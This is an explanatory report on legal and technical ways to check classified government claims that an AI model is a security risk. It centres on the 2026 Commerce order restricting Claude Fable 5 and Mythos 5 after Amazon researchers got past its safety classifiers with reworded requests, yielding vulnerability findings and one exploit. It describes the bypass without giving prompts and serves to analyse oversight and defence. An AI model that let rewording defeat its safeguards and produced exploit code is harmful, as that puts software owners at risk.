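# Checking secret government claims that an AI model is a security risk

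## Classified evidence and who may see it

A government that restricts an AI model on security grounds may keep its evidence from the company that built the model. This happened on June 12, 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern. Officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. Anthropic reviewed and responded to a report that it believed was the basis of the order. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the government published neither the order nor the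 reason for it.

### Classification and clearance

An outsider's options for dealing with such a claim depend first on what kind of secret the evidence is. In the United States, the president sets the rules for official secrets. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) contains the rules that a federal appeals court was still applying in July 2025. Information is classified when an authorized official has formally determined that it needs protection and has marked it as secret. The official must be able to identify or describe the harm that disclosure would do. The level depends on how severe that harm would be: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

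The information must also fall into one of eight categories. Those most likely to matter for an AI model are intelligence sources and methods, information from foreign governments, scientific or technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems relating to national security. An agency's write-up of a working jailbreak could plausibly fit either of the last two. Agencies have to mark, roughly paragraph by paragraph, which parts of a document are classified. If the classified part is small, they should move it into a separate addendum whenever practicable. A file about a dangerous model will therefore often have an unclassified part.

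To read the classified part of the evidence, a person needs three things: an agency's finding that they are eligible, usually called a security clearance; a signed nondisclosure agreement; and a need to know. The need to know is the obstacle for outsiders. Officials decide whether the person requires that specific information to perform or assist in a lawful government function, and a company defending itself against an agency does not clearly meet that test. The officials who decide are in the executive branch, which is also making the accusation.

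The Defense Department's security agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic already had this clearance when the department decided in early 2026 to treat the company as a supply chain risk, but the company learned the factual basis for that decision only after it had sued.

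In an emergency, an agency head may disclose classified information to people who would otherwise be ineligible when necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. So an agency that truly feared an attack through a jailbroken model could lawfully brief the developer's engineers immediately, even if they lacked security clearances.

### What a court must let the company see

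A company that sues over a government decision usually argues about the administrative record, the papers the agency says it relied on. The record limits the agency to the reasons it had at the time. In the Pentagon case, the government's lawyers pointed to a press article about a memo by Anthropic's chief executive, but the article was dated March 4, 2026, a day after the formal designation.

Where part of the record is classified, the government can ask for ex parte, in camera review: a judge reads the evidence in private after hearing about it from one side only. One Commerce Department rule, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Classified national security information* (2021), is typical in its brevity. If a decision rested on classified information, the department may submit that information to the reviewing court ex parte and in camera. The rule's other sentence adds that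 none of this gives anyone a right to review in the first place. (The rule belongs to a different program from the one behind the June 2026 order.)

What limits this practice is the Fifth Amendment, under which the federal government may not deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. How much process is due depends on a balancing test that the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had lost his disability benefits and argued that the government owed him a hearing before it stopped paying. The test has three factors:

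1. the private interest that the government's action affects;
2. the risk that the procedures used will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and burden of those safeguards.

In Mathews v. Eldridge, the Supreme Court listed factors for deciding how much process is due but gave them no weights and no common scale. Eldridge lost his claim to a hearing before his disability benefits were cut off, partly because he would get full back payment if he won later, and partly because the benefits decision relied mostly on medical reports, which can be judged well enough in writing. The parties disagreed about how often the agency made mistakes, with figures ranging from 3.3 to 58.6 percent depending on what they counted. When the evidence is secret, nobody outside the government has the data to dispute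 the error rate.

But Eldridge lost in a case where his side had access to the file. He could not personally read the medical reports in it, but the Court thought this odd restriction insignificant because any representative he chose, even a friend or relative, could read everything. The agency also had to send him a summary of its evidence and its tentative reasons before ending his benefits. The essence of due process, in the words the Court adopted, is "notice of the case against him and opportunity to meet it." Without access to the file, the second factor becomes very hard to assess, because the person best placed to spot a mistake does not know what to look for.

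The leading case on partly classified evidence is *Ralls v. CFIUS*, decided in 2014 by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In 2012 the Ralls Corporation bought four companies with wind farm projects near restricted airspace in Oregon. President Obama blocked the purchase on the advice of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign acquisitions for security risks. Ralls had met the committee's officials, made a presentation and answered their questions. The court held that this was not enough, because Ralls never had the chance to address the officials' actual concerns. Due process required at least notice of the action, access to the unclassified evidence behind it, and an opportunity to rebut that evidence. National security justified withholding only the classified evidence. The judges had to ask the government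 which kind of evidence it had used, and its lawyer said it had used both.

Rulings like this one distinguish classified information from withheld evidence, which is everything the government does not share, whether or not it is classified. An agency may withhold an unclassified paper for no stated reason, or because it claims executive privilege, a president's right to keep certain internal deliberations confidential. The D.C. Circuit left open whether the privilege would have worked against Ralls. A company has a strong claim to see withheld unclassified evidence but almost none to see classified evidence. The law firm Wiley's *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls* reports that, on remand, the trial court gave Ralls access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it in writing, after which CFIUS was to make a new recommendation. The government then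 produced unclassified documents that it had kept from Ralls, according to vLex's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*.

Trade secrets are a third kind of protected information, and they belong to the developer. A developer keeps its model's weights, training methods and safety classifier designs (filters that block dangerous requests or answers) confidential to keep them from competitors. The government can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it, so a company's internal notes do not become classified just because they are sensitive. A dispute over a jailbreak is likely to involve both classified information and trade secrets, and anyone trying to settle it needs some of what the agency knows about the attack and some of what the company knows about the safeguard.

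In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied the *Mathews* test to an AI company. Anthropic's interest was substantial because the Pentagon designation branded it an adversary and ended its right to compete for defense work. The company put the cost at billions of dollars in 2026 alone. On the risk of error, the department's whole analysis was a four-page memorandum. The department mainly feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic's declarations explained, and the government did not dispute, that the company cannot reach a model once the department has deployed it and that any new version must first go through the department's own testing. The judge concluded that the risk assessment rested on a basic misunderstanding of the technology, which Anthropic could easily have corrected if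 asked.

The government replied that Anthropic could seek reconsideration afterwards, and that the statute allowed it to limit disclosure. Judge Lin accepted that a real emergency can justify acting first, as when a suspected terrorist group might move its money before a freeze. She also noted that some foreign targets have no due process rights. But the government had shown no urgency, and it could hardly claim that the evidence it had withheld from Anthropic was too sensitive to share when it had filed the entire administrative record on the public docket. This is one trial court's ruling, and Anthropic's related case in the D.C. Circuit was still undecided when Judge Lin issued it.

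### Reasons for secrecy, and its risks

The government has good reasons to withhold some evidence, though some of those reasons justify more secrecy than others. If a finding came from an informant, an intercepted message or an ally's laboratory, telling the company might expose the source, and telling it in confidence is only somewhat safer than telling the world. Allies' information has special protection for this reason. Under Obama's classification order, officials presume that disclosing it without authorization damages national security.

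An unpatched vulnerability is a strong reason not to publish the evidence, but a weak reason not to share it privately with the developer. Publishing a working jailbreak before there is a fix gives everyone the instructions, but the developer's engineers can't repair a weakness that nobody will describe to them. The exception is when an agency distrusts the developer and doesn't want to tip it off. According to Lawfare, the government defended the Pentagon designation on roughly those grounds, citing distrust of Anthropic and a concern that undisclosed guardrails in the company's products could endanger troops and civilians.

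But secrecy can also hide mistakes. The Pentagon's mistake about deployed models came to light because the memorandum was unclassified and Anthropic's staff eventually read it. If the department had classified it, the rule in *Ralls* would have let officials keep it from the company. A judge reading it alone would have seen a senior official state confidently that Anthropic could switch off a model in wartime, and might not have been able to tell that this was wrong.

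Secrecy can also hide the government's motive. Judge Lin found that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government. She relied partly on an email that a senior official sent the company the day after the formal designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a contract. A closed file might not have included that email. The June 2026 order drew similar suspicion, and Just Security observed that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by publishing guidance on the threat.

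The executive order on classification bars officials from classifying information to hide a violation of law or an administrative error, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify something, they should not classify it. But enforcement is almost entirely internal. Only people already authorized to hold the information can use the procedure for challenging its classification, and the order gives outsiders no right enforceable in court. An agency's procedural mistakes may not help an outsider either. Notice & Comment's *FOIA and Classification Procedures* (2025) reports that in July 2025 a D.C. Circuit panel let an agency withhold records from a requester although the agency had missed some of the order's procedural steps.

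Courts do not require a company to prove that its answer would have changed the outcome. In a 2001 case about an Iranian opposition group that the State Department had labeled a terrorist organization, the D.C. Circuit said it had no reason to presume that the group's evidence would have changed the Secretary's mind. But because the group had been denied the required procedure, the court could not presume the opposite either.

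### Five questions for any mechanism

Courts, legislatures and cryptographers have come up with many ways to test a claim without publishing the evidence, from having a judge read it alone to using a mathematical proof. The same five questions apply to all of them.

1. Who sees the evidence? It might be a judge, the company's own lawyer, an outside adviser, a testing laboratory or the company's engineers. It also matters whether they see the evidence itself or somebody's summary of it, and whether their job is to help the company, the court or the agency.

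2. Can that person consult people who understand the model? Eldridge's friend or relative could make something of a medical report. The error in the Pentagon memorandum took declarations from Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector work to expose. A lawyer who had read the same memorandum in a locked room, and could not ask an engineer about it, might well have let it stand.

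3. Can the technical finding be re-run? In fiscal 1973 the disability agencies ordered fresh medical examinations in roughly 30 to 40 percent of appealed cases, which is a better check than rereading the old ones. A jailbreak allows the same thing in principle. Someone with the prompts and the right version of the model can try the attack again, and can try it on competing models to see whether the danger is peculiar to this one. A claim that officials cannot trust a company has no such test.

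4. What might leak? The candidates are the source, an ally's confidence, the attack itself and the company's trade secrets, and a mechanism that protects one of them may expose another. Even a careful summary carries some risk, since a skilled attacker may need only a hint about where the weakness lies.

5. How long does it take? Anthropic sued over the Pentagon designation on March 9, 2026, won a preliminary injunction 17 days later and waited until August 27 for judgment, with nothing secret in the record to slow things down. Ralls waited nearly two years between the president's order and the appeal ruling that entitled it to see the unclassified evidence. The D.C. Circuit noted in that case that a temporary CFIUS order can last ninety days at most, while trial and appeal routinely take more than twelve months, so an order of that kind will be gone before the courts can finish reviewing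 it.

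## What a risk claim asserts, and the order against Fable 5

An official who calls an AI model a security risk is claiming that the dangerous behavior is real and repeatable, that it gives users something they could not get elsewhere, that serious harm is likely to follow, and that the restriction fits the harm. Each claim needs different evidence, and the government may have good reason to keep some of that evidence secret but not the rest.

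Repeatability is the easiest to test. Models do not always give the same answer to the same request, so a tester needs the prompts, the exact version of the model and its safeguards, and enough attempts to estimate how often the attack succeeds. The prompts should go to the developer and otherwise stay private until the developer has fixed the weakness. Officials could publish the success rate immediately, because on its own it is of little use to an attacker.

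To find out whether the behavior gives users an advantage, the tester has to run the same tasks on other models and with ordinary hacking tools. The choice of tasks matters a lot because every model succeeds on easy ones, and the comparison then shows little about what the strongest model could do with hard ones. Officials can nearly always publish the result. The main exception is a comparison with something secret, such as a hacking tool that only an intelligence agency has. Officials can also publish the tasks if these involve software flaws that are already patched.

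Likely harm depends on who wants to misuse the model, whether they know the technique, and how well their targets can defend themselves, as much as on the software. Secrecy is easiest to justify for this part of a risk claim, because the evidence might be an intercepted message showing that a foreign group is already using the jailbreak, or a list of unpatched government systems.

Hardly any of the evidence about whether an order fits the risk needs to be secret. Anyone who reads the order can see whom it covers, the people who lose access can describe how it affects them, and engineers can openly discuss alternatives such as blocking one technique or cutting off one group of users. An official may have to keep secret why one foreign company is dangerous, but it is hard to imagine a secret that would explain a ban on every foreign person.

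### From the launch to the letter

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its program that lets trusted organizations use such models to defend software. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safety classifiers blocked clearly dangerous and ambiguous requests, along with many that were probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin.

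Researchers at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 that week and found a way past the safeguards. In *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) describe what happened next, based on accounts from people on several sides. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and added that the cyber capabilities of all the leading models worried him. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

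It is unclear why Amazon ran the tests. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model.

On Friday, June 12, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, but it did not. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and violations would carry criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report on the letter. Anthropic said that night that what officials had told it verbally concerned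 one narrow technique for getting the model to deal with flaws in a particular body of code.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone, although Lutnick had not ordered a general shutdown.

### The administration's account

David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who now helps lead President Trump's council of science advisers, gave the fullest public defense of the order. On June 13 he posted on X that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused and the administration then reluctantly imposed the export control. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes his claim that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon."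 Sacks also accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety and denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports the government's underlying worry, that the models' hacking abilities would reach "people who shouldn't have them."

One unnamed official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Another told Axios that no other model counted as a national security threat because none had reached the level of Mythos, and that any future model at that level would have to go through the administration first.

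This argument is stronger than many of its critics allowed. Amazon's researchers had demonstrated the bypass on simple tasks, but the safeguards protected a model that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release without them. If a reworded request could get past the filter once, another might get further, and officials could not know in a day how much further. On this view, it hardly matters that weaker models could manage the same simple tasks. But the argument rests on a guess about what the bypass could unlock, and testers could have tested that guess by trying the same technique on harder targets.

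The two sides disagree about the day's events, so it is unclear whether Amodei refused to pull the model. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull it. A source at the company said the first warning of a national security threat came in a 1 p.m. call, without details. Bessent told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision, according to the Politico report that Nolan cites. Both sides say Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow, and the model stayed online until the letter came.

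Whether he refused to *fix* it depends on what officials meant by a fix, and Sacks's statement is consistent with two possible demands. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts say no known technique provides. The other possible demand was to block the one technique that Amazon had found, which Anthropic did within 18 days.

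### How the claims held up

Nobody seriously disputed that Amazon's technique worked, but people differed about what it had produced. On June 12 Anthropic described a small number of minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. In a post quoted by thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, she wrote that the researchers had used open-source code with publicly cataloged flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request but complied with a reworded one. According to a similar summary in Fortune (2026), the researchers then needed a manual process to turn the model's output into scripts. On June 30 Anthropic added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a fact its first statement had left out. That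 code is the part of the report closest to the cyber weapon Sacks described.

The evidence on advantage is the strongest in the affair, and it went against the order. Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models. Many less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. If Haiku, Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, can do what the government feared, the demonstration was not evidence of a new danger.

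Anthropic ran its tests in its own defense, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked for this kind of comparison when they wrote to Lutnick on June 18. In Rep. Liccardo's office's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked whether the capability was unique to one developer or model, whether the department had judged all models by the same standard and, if so, what the results were. They also asked for the factual basis for the order, an explanation of the technical evaluations behind it, and the names of the agencies, contractors or outside evaluators involved.

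Moussouris reached a similar conclusion after reading the report. She told Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking questions normal defenders would ask, and that the government's response was far out of line with the report's contents. She appears to have been the only outside expert who had read it, and Anthropic had chosen her.

Anthropic also gives a reason to think the technique Amazon demonstrated could not have gone much further. It says the bypass reached only into the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that Fable 5 blocks as a precaution, and exposed none of the abilities specific to Mythos. By June 30 nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards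 and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That carries some weight because CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order, but the public has only Anthropic's paraphrase of the finding, without the tests behind it.

An outsider can check almost nothing about likely harm. Semafor reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, and Nolan notes that the outlet could not tell how officials had come to suspect this. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company. If the suspicion was right, it could have changed the whole assessment, because a weak jailbreak used by a state's hackers deserves more attention than a strong one in a laboratory. An agency might properly refuse to publish such evidence, but withholding it from Anthropic is harder to defend, since the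 company's staff could have searched the logs. Anthropic was keeping 30 days of Fable 5 customer data for this purpose.

A separate worry about foreign access helps explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and so hardly needed to be jailbroken. According to Washington Post reporting cited by Herrera and Nolan, the administration had approved a list of 111 organizations for access to Anthropic's earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Other news accounts suggest this was SK Telecom, which denied any such link. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before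 Fable 5 came out. The jailbreak may therefore have prompted the order without being its only cause, and a company that responds only to the jailbreak claim has not addressed all of the officials' concerns.

The order fitted the stated danger badly. If the problem was one technique, Anthropic could block it. If it was Chinese hackers, the ban did not need to cover Anthropic's Canadian customers or the UK's AI Security Institute, which lost access while it was evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). If it was a general danger from capable models, it is odd to restrict access by nationality. The critics included people who take security seriously. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called the across-the-board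 restriction "highly questionable." It also quotes an open letter led by the security executive Alex Stamos, whose signatories complained that the government had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it. The best case for the order on this point is that it was a stopgap. It is reasonable to ask for a pause of a few weeks while agencies patch their systems, but that aim does not require restricting users by nationality.

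The new safety classifier that Anthropic trained with the government's help blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. When it blocks a request, users see a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic admits that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99 percent figure covers only that one technique and does not show how well the safeguards would work against new ones.

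Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to score future jailbreaks on four criteria. Two would measure advantage: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools and how many kinds of attack it works for. The other two bear on likely harm: how much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack and how easily people can find it. Companies that sell models are drafting the scale, which is a reason for caution, but scores like these would let an agency publish the severity of a finding without publishing the prompts. The criteria don't cover whether a government's response is proportionate.

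### Whether the evidence was classified

The published accounts don't establish whether the government formally classified any of its evidence. Amazon's report was probably unclassified, because a private company wrote it and Anthropic passed it to an outside expert who then described it in public. If officials asked Amazon for feedback on the model, they might have been able to classify the report as work produced for the government, but no source says they did so.

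The grounds for suspecting a Chinese-linked group could well be classified, and so could the National Security Agency's reasons for wanting export controls in advance. The members of Congress offered Lutnick a classified roundtable "if necessary," which suggests that they did not know whether the information was classified.

The answer would matter in court, because the *Ralls* ruling entitles a company only to unclassified evidence. Anthropic already had a copy of the report that it believed had led to the order. It did not have the government's own reasoning, which was either classified or simply withheld, so it did not know which tests officials had run, if any, or what they had inferred from Amazon's tests.

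### The release in two steps

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which lifted the license requirement for Mythos 5 only for a list of named entities, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. In the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", that appropriate safeguards were in place, and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The exemption also covered foreign employees of Anthropic and of the listed organizations.

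The version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes more sense if officials cared mostly about who held the model than if they cared mostly about the jailbreak.

Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models on June 30 in a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter. Anthropic restored access on July 1. Some aggregator websites wrongly date the restoration to June 18, when the two sides were still working on a deal and Herrera and Nolan could not say how the models would return. The error may come from the order having lasted 18 days.

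It is unclear from the public record whether a technical fix or a political settlement led the department to end the order. Anthropic had a new classifier by then. It had also promised the government expanded access to its most capable models and their safeguards before release, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent the two weeks working with the company to ensure that Fable 5 had "alignment" with US interests. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), from the law firm Spencer Fane, advises careful scrutiny of the terms for a similar reason.

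### The power behind the letter

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally controls exports by publishing rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. But BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it now needs a license for some kind of transaction, without public notice or a waiting period. The department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security, and they often come before a public rule. The Anthropic letter stayed private for four days, until Bloomberg published it on June 16.

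Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions Lutnick relied on. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the finding of such a risk has some basis in the public record, given the models' reported hacking abilities. But it knows of no precedent for using such grounds to require a license for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick never explained which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

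It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights or source code. BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treat remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

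The government could reply that foreign laboratories can train their own models on a large number of Claude's answers, so access may leak some of the technology itself. It could also reply that the regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which, as Rozenshtein suggests, could include an answer that helps somebody build a cyberattack tool. The Harvard Law Review essay finds neither reply convincing here. On the first, a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from a program's machine-readable code to its source, yet the regulations do not treat giving that code to a foreign national in the United States as an export. On the second, Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. Opinion is split. Rozenshtein called the legal framework at least plausible on its face, while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera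 and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground."

### What a court could still review

A judge may never answer these questions. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), courts can set aside most federal agencies' decisions if they are arbitrary or lack support in the evidence. But Section 4821(a) of *Title 50* of the U.S. Code provides that, with two narrow exceptions, functions under the Export Control Reform Act "shall not be subject to" the APA's provisions on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review. So the department did not have to consult the public before it acted against Fable 5, and it does not have to defend its reasoning in court under the APA's usual standards.

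A company can still argue that the department exceeded its legal powers (an ultra vires claim), but this rarely works. FedEx tried it after paying $500,000 to settle charges that it had shipped aircraft parts without the required licenses. The D.C. Circuit held in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022) that ordinary errors of law or fact are not enough, and that the agency must have plainly exceeded a limit set by Congress.

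Eleven days later the same court decided *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), a case about disputed facts. The department had put Changji Esquel, a textile company with a spinning mill in China's Xinjiang region, on a list of foreign firms that generally may not receive American exports, saying that the company used forced labor. Changji denied this and pointed out that the department's own regulation requires "specific and articulable facts." The D.C. Circuit would not examine the evidence. It doubted that breaking a regulation could support an ultra vires claim at all, and held that in any event ultra vires review does not extend to whether an agency got its facts right.

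This is bad for AI developers. A court that followed *Changji* would not consider whether the jailbreak worked or whether Haiku 4.5 could do the same thing. Even the good argument that remote access is not an export would be weaker, because much of it rests on BIS's regulations and advisory opinions, and a company needs to point to a clear command in the statute.

The members of Congress may have found a better candidate in the interagency and public notice process set out in section 4817(b)(2)(B) of the statute. They asked Lutnick whether the department had followed it. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. A court would have to decide whether the process applies to a letter like this one. In *Changji*, the judges read the Act in the government's favor, relying on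 a catch-all clause that lets the department take any other action needed to carry out the Act, as long as no law prohibits it.

The federal appeals court for the western states, where Anthropic has its headquarters, takes an even narrower view of what courts can review. Hall Approved's *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* summarizes a 2021 ruling about computer files for 3D-printed guns, in which that court held that Congress had made the State Department's functions under the Act effectively unreviewable. A developer would therefore do better to sue in Washington, D.C.

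Section 4821 does not mention constitutional claims. A trial court considered FedEx's due process argument on its merits and rejected it, and FedEx did not appeal that part of the ruling. A different due process claim, the one that succeeded in *Ralls*, would help most with secret evidence, though the government would reply that it faced an emergency.

In a First Amendment case, a judge would review the breadth of the order. EFF, the digital rights group that challenged export controls on encryption software in the 1990s, argues that restrictions on access to AI models raise the same free speech concerns as those controls did. If a court agreed, the government would have to justify a worldwide ban, though courts have not settled whether a model's answers count as protected speech. A company could also argue that Congress gave too much of its lawmaking power to the department. *Out of Control*,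 an article in the Chicago Journal of International Law on a related export rule, considers all such challenges relatively unlikely to succeed.

While Anthropic negotiated, one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, has developers in Canada who lost access on June 12. It sued on June 23, arguing that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, the emergency economic powers statute and the APA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. A week later, Lutnick withdrew the license requirement, so little of the order remained for the court to cancel.

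## How far judges defer to a security judgment

A court defers when it gives weight to the government's judgment instead of forming its own. If it gives that judgment enough weight, a company can read the whole case against it, answer every point, and still lose. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic is an example, because secrecy seems to have played no part in the outcome. The government filed its whole record publicly in California. For the D.C. Circuit, the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists no sealed or classified filing through late August 2026. On August 27 Judge Lin ruled the designation illegal. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld a companion designation by two votes to one.

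### One dispute, two statutes

US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the fall of 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the mass surveillance AI makes possible.

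On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. He said that if Amodei refused, the department would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs. Hegseth was thus threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors.

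The formal decisions are dated March 3 and rest on two statutes, so there were two cases. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems, and Anthropic challenged its designation under that section before Judge Lin. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives a similar power to the head of any executive agency, and challenges under it go straight to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic received the section 4713 determination on March 19, ten days after it had sued.

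### What each court needed the government to prove

Under section 3252, a supply chain risk exists when an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it, or otherwise subvert it in order to spy on, disrupt or degrade it. Judge Lin, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, read this as a law about covert acts. Congress had been worried about counterfeit parts and malicious code, and the department's own 2012 instructions described the threat as sabotage by foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements." A company that openly insists on its contract terms is not acting covertly, even if it is difficult to deal with.

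The 2018 act borrows much of section 3252's wording but does not require an adversary, and it replaces "subvert" with "manipulate." Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that joined a brief supporting Anthropic, explains how the majority read the act. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On that reading, neither word requires a bad motive, and the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it."

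This reading decided most of the case. Anthropic did not dispute that it had insisted on two restrictions, and if insisting on restrictions can count as manipulating the product to deny its use, the department hardly needs technical evidence. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's conclusion that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk that the statute covers. Judge Lin had called the record before her slim. Both descriptions can be right, since showing that a supplier limits how its product may be used takes much less evidence than showing that it might commit sabotage.

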